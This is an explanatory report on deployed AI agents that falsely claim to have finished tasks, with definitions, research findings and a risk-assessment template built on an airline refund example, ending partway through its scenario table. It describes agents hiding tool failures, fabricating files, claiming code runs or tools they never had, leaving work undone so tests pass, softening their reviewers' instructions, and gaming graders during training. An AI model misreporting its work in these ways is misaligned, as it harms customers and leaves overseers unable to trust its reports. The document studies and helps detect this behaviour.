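# False reports of success by deployed AI agents: assessing the risk and deciding what to fix first

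## What counts as a false report of success

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling outside programs such as databases, browsers and command lines. Companies use agents to issue refunds, change code, review files and book travel. The person who asked for the work rarely watches it happen and usually learns the outcome from the agent's closing message, which can be wrong about what the agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, although the database has no record of it.

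A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside program, together with the result. Looking up the booking is one call, and issuing the refund is another. The run log is the full record of the agent's steps, calls and results (papers call it the trajectory or the transcript). The final report is what the agent tells the customer at the end, and the system state is what is true in the database and the payment system once the agent has stopped. The final report can also be a status value. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps that Advani also analysed, the report is the "success" or "fail" that the agent writes into a database field to close a task.

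### Variants of the refund

A false success is a final report of completion that the system state contradicts, as in the airline case. The definition applies whether the agent never sent the refund request or sent it and received an error. A false success can also occur when most of the work is done. A user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, later found that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

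An overclaim is a final report of work that the agent's own run log shows it did not do. Suppose an agent writes that it checked the fare rules and refunded the $686. The customer receives the money and the fare allows the refund, but the log contains no lookup of the fare rules, so the statement that the agent checked them is an overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced this definition for agents that review files. The definition concerns only whether the agent did the work it reported, not whether the result is correct.

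An unverified claim is a report of an action whose effect the agent never checked. Here the agent sends the refund request, receives a message that the request is in a queue, and tells the customer that the money is on her card. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records, and they warn that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. In one of their cases, a coding agent ran a formatting checker, kept only the summary line saying that the checker had looked at 236 files and applied no fixes, and announced "All clean." That line showed that the check had run but not that it had found no errors, and a later check did find a formatting error.

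If the queued refund goes through, the claim was true and the customer loses nothing. The claim is still a risk, because the agent would have written the same sentence if the queue had dropped her refund. The accuracy of such reports depends entirely on the payment system working, and the agent gives no warning when that system fails. Until it fails, a reviewer who counts only the claims that turned out false will rate the agent as flawless.

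It is harder to say how much checking is enough. Yang and colleagues accepted an agent's claim that an install command had generated a certain file, because the file had been absent before, the command succeeded, and the command normally produces that file. Their automated detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. By a strict standard the claim is unverified, though few developers would object to it. For a refund, the answer depends on what the payment tool's success message guarantees, and somebody has to find that out before labelling any runs.

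A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the customer asks for refunds of both her fare and a $40 seat fee. The agent refunds the fare, does nothing about the seat fee, and reports that her $686 is on its way. Smyth and colleagues call a report an omission when it leaves such a gap undisclosed without explicitly claiming that the work is complete. The term "misleading report" covers false success, overclaims and omissions. An unverified claim doesn't count as misleading until someone establishes that it was false.

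In an honest failure, the payment system rejects the refund and the agent tells the customer so or transfers her to a human. She has no refund in this case either, but she knows it and can act.

Published labels do not always distinguish these cases. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without any attack, uses the label "state false report" for failed, partial and unknown outcomes that an agent reports as success, such as an email that was never sent, an order still in draft, or five files reported as uploaded when two had failed. Because the label includes unknown outcomes, counting its uses does not give the number of false successes.

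### The condition in symbols

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, state the failure formally. Let $g$ be the user's goal, $\tau$ the run log and $R_f$ the final report. A function $\Phi$ judges whether the agent achieved the goal and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, and it can work from either the log or the report. The agent has misreported when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

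The inequality holds when the task scores higher judged from the final report than from the run log. Since each side can only be 0 or 1, this happens only when the report reads as a success and the log shows a failure. If the airline agent reported a refund it never issued, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. If the agent honestly reports a failure, both sides are 0.

The condition is too coarse to catch every false statement. An agent that issues a correct refund but also claims a fare-rules check it never made scores 1 on both sides, unless the goal included the check. Whether the condition catches the omitted seat fee depends on how one reads the report. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, restate the condition as $\phi_{\text{exec}} < \phi_{\text{report}}$ and set the right-hand side to 1 whenever the report "claims or strongly implies" completion, which is loose enough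 to catch many omissions. They also name the reverse error, in which the agent finishes a task but does not report it as finished, and leave it out of their study. An airline has more reason to consider this error, because a customer who is told that nothing happened may ask again and be refunded twice.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues disabled tools, supplied irrelevant files or asked for documents that did not exist, so the agent could not complete the task as asked. A second language model then had to decide mainly whether the response admitted this. In live use, the assessor must also determine what the agent actually did, and the verdict depends on what evidence the assessor consults.

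### Run log or system state

The formal definition treats $\tau$ as a complete and accurate history of states, actions and observations. A deployed agent's log usually shows only what the agent requested and what the tools returned, and a tool can return a confirmation for a refund that never reaches the database. If the agent then reports that the refund went through, the report matches the log but is false when checked against $\tau$.

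| What happened | Final report | Against the system state | Against the run log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent no refund request | "I have processed your refund" | False | False |
| The tool confirmed the refund; the database kept no record | "I have processed your refund" | False | Supported |
| The refund went through; the agent never looked up the fare rules | "I checked the rules and processed your refund" | Refund confirmed | False about the check |
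| The refund joined a queue and later went through | "The money is on your card" | True in the end | Not established |
| The payment system rejected the refund | "I could not issue your refund" | True | True |

An assessor who reads only the logs would pass the agent with the faulty payment tool, because it produced a false success but no overclaim. The agent that made up the fare check produced an overclaim but no false success, which an assessor who queries only the database would pass.

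Some work can be judged only from the log. Reading a file, for example, normally changes nothing in the file system, so Smyth and colleagues rely on the log alone. They apply a lenient test, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it appears in the tools' output.

The term "overclaim" can also mislead. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, uses it for a claim of success on an attempt that an independent verifier judged a failure. This is a false success in the terms above, and the benchmark's overclaim rate does not measure the same thing as Smyth and colleagues' rate.

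Advani's labels can count a truthful report as a false success. His main data come from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that scores a run 1 if the final state matches the task specification and 0 if it does not. He labels a failed run a false success when its closing message contains wording such as "successfully" or "all set" and no wording that admits failure or transfers the customer. An agent that issued a refund against the airline's policy, and truthfully said it had "successfully" issued it, would therefore be labelled a false success. A manual check of 100 such labels supported 92% of them, so these cases must be uncommon if the annotator was looking for them, but anyone who copies the method should check for them.

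### Neighbouring failures

An agent can also be wrong about the world. One agent tested in *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) told an airline customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that the policy does not contain. This error may harm the customer, but the agent made no claim about its own work. Smyth and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which one checks against the input or knowledge of the world, from overclaims, which one checks against tool records that the agent already had in its context. Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful" to cover more than misreported work. Of the 339 claims they classified, 42 were faulty technical explanations, such as a wrong rule about what a tool prints.

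A harmful action that the agent reports truthfully is a different problem. If the agent refunds $686 to the wrong customer and reports exactly that, the report is accurate and lets somebody reverse the payment. For this reason, the annotation rules of *HINTBench* treat the action and the report as separate steps. An agent that tries to edit a title with a read-only account makes one error, and it makes a second if it then says that it changed the title.

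The hardest case to separate is corrupt success, Cao and colleagues' term for a correct end state reached through a broken procedure. Their method multiplies a benchmark's success score by six pass-or-fail checks, including compliance with policy and agreement between the agent's claims and its actions, so a single violation reduces the score to zero. In one run, a customer with regular membership insisted that she was a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile and saw that she was a regular member, but handed her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had made the lookup and had not changed the database.

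Advani treats corrupt success and false success as disjoint. They are disjoint by his definitions, because corrupt success occurs only in runs that the benchmark passes and false success only in runs that it fails. An overclaim can occur in either kind of run. For example, an agent that refunds the $686 without the identity check that policy requires has produced a corrupt success. If it also tells the customer that it verified her identity, the same run contains an overclaim, which Cao and colleagues list as a "claimed not executed" error.

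A missing tool call does not by itself show that an agent falsely reported success. In one of their cases, a simulated customer agreed to a $186 booking and no booking followed, which the judging model flagged as a violation. But the simulator had ended the conversation in the same message as the customer's "yes", so the agent never got a turn to book or report anything.

### The word "deception"

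Guo and colleagues call the behaviour "agentic upward deception", after the way subordinates in organisations hide bad news from superiors. They define it as an emergent behaviour that exploits how little the user can see, and they say it can arise without any objective to deceive. They score an agent that makes up a file as honest if the agent discloses, or the file hints, that the content is synthetic. Elsewhere, however, they refer to "deliberate concealment". Their evidence for this is a set of logs in which the agent's own search found nothing ("Dose found: None") and the agent then gave a definite dose. The logs are good evidence that the agent had the contrary information in its context, but weaker evidence that it intended to conceal it.

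Others have moved away from the word "deception". Smyth and colleagues use a definition that requires no inference about intent, and they distinguish overclaiming from the strategic deception examined in studies where researchers give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide. Xu and colleagues find "deception" ambiguous and call the mismatch "completion unfaithfulness" instead. Advani suggests that false success can be considered a form of hallucination about task completion, though one triggered by the agent's own tool outputs. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of simulated robots, offers two explanations for agents that report success after making no progress. The model may misjudge the state of the task, or it may report success as a default way to exit. The behaviour recorded in the study is consistent with both.

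The customer is short $686 whichever of these explanations is right, so an assessor can count the failures and grade the harm without choosing between them. The choice of word still affects what the assessor expects a remedy to do. If the agent misjudged the state, showing it the database after the refund should help. If it reported success despite an error message already in its context, a second error message may change little, and something outside the agent probably has to compare the report with the records. People are inclined to assume the agent misjudged the state when they hear "hallucination", and that it disregarded the error when they hear "deception". The assessor can often tell which happened without inferring intent, because the run log shows whether a tool had returned the contrary evidence before the agent wrote its report.

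Intent, or something that works like it, matters more when one uses test results to estimate how often agents make false reports in live use. Smyth and colleagues kept their prompts neutral because a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. They note that their rates would be a lower bound if models overclaim more when they believe they are unobserved. If the false reports are plain errors, there is no particular reason to expect higher rates in live use. An entry in a risk register can leave the question of intent open and still be precise. It can record that the agent reported a $686 refund, that the database has none, and whether the payment tool had returned an error first.

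## Why agents report work they did not do

When an action fails, the software around a language model often just adds the error message to the conversation and asks the model for its next step. An ordinary program would halt, unless a programmer had written instructions for carrying on. If a payment system rejects a refund, the rejection is then one line of text among search results and file contents, and only the model's judgement keeps the agent from confirming the refund anyway.

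### Tool errors that arrive as text

Guo and colleagues tested what agents do at that moment by deliberately breaking their tools, a method called fault injection. They gave 200 tasks in eight settings, including medicine and education, to agents built on 11 language models. The requests were routine, such as answering a question about an attached file, or downloading a document, saving it under a given name and analysing it. The wording included no pressure to lie and no warning against inventing material.

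The agents ran on smolagents, a framework in which the model calls tools by writing Python code and submits its answer through a "final_answer" tool. They could search the web and list the files in a directory, but the file-reading tools often returned a simulated error, and import restrictions stopped the agents from reading files with their own code. GPT-5, the judge, received the request, the document and the agent's answer.

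| Obstacle | Failure not reported, average | Lowest and highest model | Fabricated file, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool does not work | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1), 97.5% (Kimi K2) | not measured |
| The file opens but lacks the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1), 90.0% (Kimi K2) | not measured |
| The file is unreadable; a similar one lies beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1), 90.0% (GLM-4.5) | not measured |
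| There is no download tool | 72.1% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 97.5% (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) | 22.3% |
| The document does not exist online | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5), 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) | 45.0% |

When the obstacle is an unreadable file with a similar one beside it, the figures count runs in which the agent answered from the similar file without mentioning the switch. The average is highest for an obstacle that triggers no error message, a file that opens normally but does not contain the answer. This fits the explanation from Guo and colleagues, who argue that tool failures reach the model as "lightweight textual observations", with no penalty and no instruction about what to do next. The model therefore treats them as glitches, they argue, and fills the gap from its existing knowledge. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

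A fabricated file is one that the agent wrote itself, saved under the requested name and then analysed as if it had come from the web. The rates in the table understate how often agents wrote substitutes, because GPT-5 frequently wrote them but labelled them as synthetic and so counted as honest. Guo and colleagues also report that agents invented answers to follow-up questions about the missing document in 97.2% of cases without a download tool and 90.3% where the document did not exist. These figures presumably leave out runs in which the agent was honest about the failed download, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100% without a download tool but hid the failure in only 30% of tasks.

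These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. The results come from one framework, and GPT-5 helped write the tasks, was one of the models tested, and judged the results. Since no agent could complete any task as asked, the rates measure how often an agent hides a failure once it has hit one, not the base rate of false reports. The design also lacks matching versions of the tasks with working tools. *AgentDecept* (2026), a later benchmark built on AppWorld's simulated apps, adds them.

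This also happens outside the laboratory. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a case in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He asked an agent to set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told him the task was done. When he later asked about the broken machines, the agent knew that the script had failed.

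An assessor can check for this cause by making each of a product's tools fail in turn and reading the exact text the model receives. Tools that return an empty result instead of an error deserve the most attention.

### Requests that leave no place for bad news

The wording of a request can make an unreported failure more likely. Guo and colleagues tested three models with high rates of unreported failure (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5), removing one feature of the instructions at a time.

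The answer format mattered most. Many of the file-reading tasks told the agent to pick one of several options or to reply only with a Python dictionary. Without that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Developers impose such formats because other software has to read the answer. If a refund agent must return an amount and a date, and the format has no value for "the refund did not go through", the agent can report that failure only by breaking the format. It is easy to check whether a format leaves room to report failure, since the format is normally written in the product's code.

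Chaining tasks had a weaker effect. When the agent only had to download the document, not analyse it, unreported failures fell from 90.0% to 70.0% for DeepSeek and from 62.5% to 60.0% for GLM-4.5. They fell from 90.0% to 76.3% for Kimi K2, but its starting figure does not match the main results, which average 77.5% over the same tasks and would make the drop only 1.2 points. Shorter requests did not reduce fabrication, which stayed at 52.5% for DeepSeek and rose by five or six points for the other models.

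Guo and colleagues also suspected that describing a document's contents made the agent more likely to fabricate it, but removing the descriptions made little difference. DeepSeek's fabrication rate went from 52.5% to 53.8%, Kimi K2's from 51.3% to 47.5% and GLM-4.5's from 40.0% to 43.8%. The agents evidently did not need a description to invent a document's contents. Telling them explicitly to report problems, or giving them a tool for reporting failure, lowered the rates but did not eliminate fabrication.

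### Evidence lost in long runs

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run approaches this limit, some products replace the earlier part of the conversation with an automatic summary, a step called compaction. From then on, the agent works from the summary.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) traces a false report by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compaction, the step that replaces a long conversation with a summary. On 11 July 2026, the agent ran a script that was supposed to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the answers in a file. The first two queries succeeded, and their answers appeared in the terminal, but a timeout killed the script (exit code 143) before it could save them. The summary recorded both queries as completed and gave specific values, but didn't mention that the script had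 been killed.

A new session, running a different version of the model, received the summary and treated both results as confirmed. A separate chat assistant also treated them as confirmed when the user mentioned them. The output file contained only 11 attempts, all of which had failed with an error. Those entries presumably came from another run, since the killed script had not saved its results.

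The summary was partly right, because the service had answered both queries, but it did not distinguish output shown on the screen from output saved to disk. The agent in the new session had nothing in its context to contradict the claim, so repeating it to the user would be a false success but not an overclaim. An assessor therefore needs both the original run log and the text in the final agent's context.

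This is one incident from one heavy user, and Anthropic has not published enough about compaction to show whether the omission was a design decision or an oversight. The author counts three other failures from the same two days as the same pattern, which defines the pattern too broadly. In one of them, a database synchronisation had been failing for twenty days because its code never inserted any records. No error appeared, and the agent reported that the system was working. The evidence of this failure had never reached the agent, so it was not lost in a summary. Both faults are easy to test for. A tester can kill a process halfway through a long task, let the product compact its history, and ask the agent what happened, then repeat the test with a job that fails silently.

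Agents can also make false reports on long runs before any evidence disappears. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 would often declare a large task finished just before it ran out of context, with parts of the work undone. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), five times the size of Opus 4.5's. It tended to do the same at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, though less severely. He suspects that continuing was risky during training, because some training set-ups handled compaction badly or cut the attempt off at the limit. But a shortage of space cannot explain every false report. Smyth and colleagues made sure that the files in each review task fitted into every model's window, and agents still claimed to have read files they had never opened.

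### Claims passed up from subagents

Many agents can start subagents, which each do part of a job and send back a report. The main agent then relies on that report as a user normally would. If a subagent writes "refund processed" without having sent a refund request, and the main agent repeats the claim to the customer, the main agent's log contains a statement that supports the claim. Only the subagent's log shows that the request is missing.

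In documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Agents also often delegate without being asked. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 started subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. When the researchers required delegation in a separate experiment, the agents covered more files, but most of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

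Starting a subagent to check the main agent's work does not necessarily stop a false claim. Greenblatt reports that agents sometimes gave their reviewers instructions that made the reviews less critical, and that write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a worker had achieved something when it had not. An agent can also pass on a false claim when it has evidence against it. In one project, Greenblatt asked a model to merge the results of several parallel runs, one of which had plainly cheated to get a better score. The model described the approaches without flagging the cheating, but when he asked, it immediately said that it knew.

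If a product uses subagents, the assessor should find out whether it keeps their logs and where. Smyth and colleagues had to collect subagent logs separately because each coding tool they tested stored them differently.

### What the grader pays for

Greenblatt, like several developers and researchers, thinks training leads agents to claim success when they could express doubt. Missing or overlooked evidence does not explain this. Greenblatt writes that he virtually never sees a model report that it may have done a job badly.

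Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and each update makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a program that inspects the result or a language model that reads the answer. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent asked to issue a refund gets full marks for saying it did so, whether or not it did. Training then reinforces false reports as well as true ones. When the agent cannot do the task, a false report is the only way to get full marks.

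A simple model gives the condition. Let $q$ be the probability that the grader accepts a false claim of success, worth 1 point, and let $a$ be the score for an honest admission of failure. If a rejected claim scores 0, a false claim earns $q$ on average, and training favours it over the admission whenever

$$q > a$$

If admitting that the work was not done earns no reward, a false claim of success earns more on average even if the grader accepts only one such claim in a hundred. With a penalty $p$ for rejected claims, a false claim earns more than an admission only if $q-(1-q)p > a$, where $q$ is the probability that the grader accepts the false claim, $a$ is the reward for an admission, and an accepted claim earns 1. With $a=0$ and $p=1$, the grader would have to accept more than half of false claims.

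Raising $a$ is a remedy, but it can cause the opposite error. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines models trained to judge whether a program is correct or buggy. When the reward for the honest verdict on buggy programs exceeds a certain level, training also pushes the model to call correct programs buggy. On code, almost no reward level made honesty rise from the start without this side effect. At an airline, the equivalent would be an agent that reports that refunds failed when they went through.

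*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to make empty claims even though it had no tools and was only answering science questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. In one training recipe, a small model first imitated answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, and was then trained by reinforcement learning on the grader's score. It increasingly described an answer that met the criteria instead of writing one. Asked to derive a probability distribution in physics, it said that the derivation was included, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer 1.000, while an answer from another recipe, which did set out equations, got 0.648.

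After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the model's responses. Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark those responses again, with instructions to give no credit for mere claims, and the average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The model trained with the rival recipe had the same kind of grader during reinforcement learning, but the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses and regrading barely changed its score. Reinforcement learning can reward a false claim only after the model has made one, and the first model seems to have learned the habit by imitating answers written to satisfy a rubric. The effect of a weak grader therefore depends on what the model already tends to write.

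The graders used to train large commercial models are mostly secret, so the evidence about these models is less direct. In April 2025 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have run some. When asked for a prime number, it said it had tested one with a program, and when the user pointed out that the number was not prime, it blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. Transluce suggested that training that rewards correct answers may do nothing to discourage a model from inventing an account of how it reached them. It also pointed out that o3 lost its private reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had found an answer, it no longer had that record.

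OpenAI gave a similar account of the training when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It said that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task because lying can earn a high reward. It also said that it had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. OpenAI still ran the resulting deception checks on GPT-5.4 Thinking, mainly to catch regressions. Guo and colleagues credit this kind of training for GPT-5's perfect record on tasks involving documents that did not exist. But the same model hid the failure in 72.5% of tasks where the download tool was missing.

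Greenblatt bases his argument on months of work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking": the model tries to look as though it has performed well, sometimes at the expense of actually doing so. The parts that agents skipped tended to be difficult and hard for a program to check, as one would expect if training had rewarded skipping steps where a failure would show. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a body of code to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed, and it reported this as an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

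He acknowledges that this evidence has weaknesses. He mostly gives agents work that is very hard or hard to check, often lets them run for long periods without supervision, and expects fewer problems in ordinary programming. He cannot always tell whether a failure comes from a misdirected aim or a lack of ability, and he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and clearly intentional way. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. That September, Smyth and colleagues still found false claims of completion in newer models doing simpler work.

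### Gaming the grader, or learning the wrong goal

People who blame training disagree about what the model learned. It may have learned that something scores its output, and now writes whatever it expects to score well. "Refund processed" would then be an attempt to satisfy a grader, even where none exists. Alternatively, the model may have no notion of a grader. If claims of completion and completed work nearly always went together in training, the model could have learned to produce the claim, and nobody would notice until it made the claim on a task without doing the work. Researchers call this second possibility goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a standard example, a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right.

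The wrong-goal explanation does not require a careless grader. If every refund in training was possible and the grader always checked the database, no false claim earned a reward, but the model never had to learn the difference between saying it had issued a refund and issuing one. This explanation fits o3's claim about a laptop better than the careless-grader explanation does, since it is hard to see which grader would have rewarded that detail. So does the simpler explanation that the model was imitating how a person would describe such work.

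Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model does what it expects a grader to reward. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to complete the work. With a version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. If the model had only picked up a habit of claiming completion, its behavior should not have depended so much on what it was taught about the grader.

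That is good evidence that grader-following can grow during reinforcement learning, but it does not show where false reports in a finished product come from. The models tested were intermediate versions from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Breaking a promise also differs from reporting a refund that never happened. Højmark and colleagues treat grader-following as something a model may show on one kind of task but not another.

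Applying the same method to tasks like those of Guo and colleagues could settle more of the question. One copy of a model would learn that the grader reads only the final report, and the other would learn that the grader compares the report with the database. If the model is gaming the grader, false reports should be much rarer in the copy that expects a comparison. If it has learned the wrong goal, both copies should make false reports at similar rates. Training records would also help, by showing how often reports did not match the work and how the grader scored those reports. Developers hold most of these records. Neither explanation is established yet, and both could be true of one model on different tasks.

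An assessor who buys a model can still design tests that allow for both possibilities. The agent may respond to signs of a grader, so some test tasks should give no hint that anyone will check the work. If it has instead learned the wrong goal, its reports will be least reliable on failures unlike those in its training. The test set should therefore include faults specific to the product, such as a payment queue that accepts refunds and then drops them.

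## Writing a risk scenario from trigger to harm

A risk scenario describes the events in one kind of task, from the user's request to the loss. For example, a payment queue might accept refunds and then drop them. This fault becomes a risk once a customer believes the agent's report that the money is coming and stops asking for it. A shorter risk register entry, such as "the agent may misreport its work", can't be quantified because it doesn't specify the task, the fault or who loses something.

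### The five links

| Link | What to write down | Number it will need |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The task, and what the user expects to hear when it is done | Tasks of this kind per month |
| Trigger | A condition in the tools, files or run that a tester can create on purpose | Share of these tasks in which the condition occurs |
| Misleading report | The false or missing statement, and the record that contradicts it | Share of triggered tasks that end with such a report |
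| Reliance | What the user does, or stops doing, because of the report | Share of misled users who do so without checking |
| Discovery and harm | Who finds out, from what source, how long after the report, and at what cost | Length of the delay, and the loss by the end of it |

In the airline example, a customer asks the agent to refund a cancelled fare. The payment queue returns a confirmation number but never issues the payment. The agent reports that $686 is on its way, although the payment ledger shows no payment. The customer therefore stops asking and misses the deadline for disputing the charge with her bank. She finds out from her card statement, perhaps a month later.

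Each share in the table applies only to tasks that have reached the link before it. If $T$ stands for the trigger, $M$ for the misleading report and $R$ for reliance, the probability that a task ends with a user relying on a misleading report is

$$P(T)\times P(M\mid T)\times P(R\mid T,M)$$

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and the queue drops one in 500. The agent reports success in nine out of ten of those cases, and five out of six customers who receive a false report believe it. Each month, 20 refunds are lost, 18 customers receive a false report, and 15 of them wait for money that isn't coming. An assessor can later combine that count with the loss per case to rank the scenario against others.

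Keeping the links separate also helps prevent misuse of test results. For example, the 62.5% that Guo and colleagues measured with a broken file-reading tool estimates only $P(M\mid T)$. If the tool in a real product fails once in a thousand tasks, an assessor who applies 62.5% to all tasks overstates the problem a thousandfold.

The scenario should give the delay its own number because losses often grow until somebody notices. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 547 safety failures from public bug reports about coding tools. In one of them, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent appeared to complete the task, but it chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer discovered this six months later from a bill of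 $2,400 for a setup that should have cost about $30. If somebody had read the first monthly bill, the loss would have been roughly $400.

Other losses depend on a deadline. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers on day 29 that a file is missing, restoring it takes an hour's work, but by day 31 the file may be lost for good. The scenario should include any such deadline, since an average delay would not show it.

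Some of the delay passes before the user hears anything. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines 1,794 annotated runs of coding agents on 89 tasks and finds that failures typically begin early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. By the final report, the easiest time to fix the error may have passed. This is a reason to record both when the trigger occurs and when the agent reports.

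### Why false feedback causes accidents

A theory from safety engineering explains how a false report leads to a loss. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that accidents in complex systems can happen without any component breaking. She describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses each command using its "process model", its picture of the process's current state. If the feedback is false, late or missing, this picture stops matching the process, and the controller may give a command that would suit the pictured state but does damage in the real one.

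One of her cases is the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Investigators concluded that the landing legs had probably produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines, which would have been correct on the ground, but the craft was still about 40 metres up.

Leveson's method for applying the theory is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out how a controller might issue them. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it when the process needs it, gives it when doing so causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too soon or too late.

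The user of an agent is a controller in this sense, and the four kinds of unsafe command make a useful checklist for the reliance link. A customer who doesn't dispute a charge because she thinks the refund is coming fails to give a needed command. A manager who approves a contract that nobody read gives a harmful command. A developer who releases a change before the tests have run acts too early, and somebody who cancels a copy to a second disk because the agent reported the first transfer complete stops too soon. The checklist is a reminder that doing nothing counts as reliance, which is easy to miss because a customer who quietly waits produces no record.

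In many control systems, a sensor separate from the machinery supplies the feedback. An agent often both acts and reports the result. For example, an agent that issues a refund may also be the customer's only source of information about whether the refund went through, so one fault can cause both the refund and the report to go wrong.

The product also contains a further loop, in which the agent is the controller and its tools supply the feedback. A failure in this loop led to a loss of files in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that works from the command line, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The AI Incident Database's entry on *Gemini CLI* records that the agent's command to create the new folder failed, that the agent didn't recognise this, and that its attempts to move the files there overwrote all but one of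 them. Gupta described the incident in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which he posted online as anuraag2601. Readers of the post quoted a message from the agent saying that it had misinterpreted the move commands as successful.

### Searching a product for scenarios

STPA begins with losses and works back to commands. An assessor looking only for false reports can save time by listing every action the agent can report, then asking who would notice if each report were false, and when.

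The assessor can draft the list from the agent's tools. For every tool that changes something outside the conversation, there is at least one claim the agent can make at the end of a task. The tools will not cover claims to have read, compared or checked something, so the assessor should add these from a sample of real final reports. The sample may also contain claims of actions for which the agent has no tool. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes AI agents that run vending machines in the offices of technology companies. One of them, built on GPT-5, told a member of staff that it filled shopping carts at Amazon and left the last click to a human, although it had no tool for doing so. When he asked for details, it gave a name and a list of inputs for the nonexistent tool.

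For the airline, part of the finished list might look like this.

| What the agent reports | Who would notice if it were false | When |
|---|---|---|
| "I refunded your fare" | The customer, from her card statement | Within a month or so |
| "I moved you to the 9 a.m. flight" | The customer, at online check-in | The day before departure |
| "I requested a wheelchair" | The passenger, at the airport | On the day of travel |
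| "A colleague will call you" | The customer, when nobody calls | After a few days |
| "I checked the fare rules" | Nobody, unless an auditor reads the run log | Possibly never |

The rows to develop first are those where nobody would notice the error, or where somebody would notice it too late to do anything. In the wheelchair example, the passenger discovers the error as soon as she arrives, but by then the airline may have no time to arrange a wheelchair.

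It helps to ask what the person who notices the false report would be looking at. A card statement is good evidence because the bank produces it. A case history in the airline's own system is worse evidence if the agent writes the entries, because a customer or supervisor who consults it will read the same false report again.

### Six scenarios

The table below fills in the template for six kinds of work. The details are invented, and an assessor would replace them with details of the product being assessed.

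| Request | Trigger | Misleading report | Reliance | Discovery, delay and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a cancelled fare | The payment queue confirms the request and drops it | "Your $686 is on its way" | The customer stops asking and doesn't dispute the charge | The customer, from her card statement after a month; $686 if the dispute deadline has passed |
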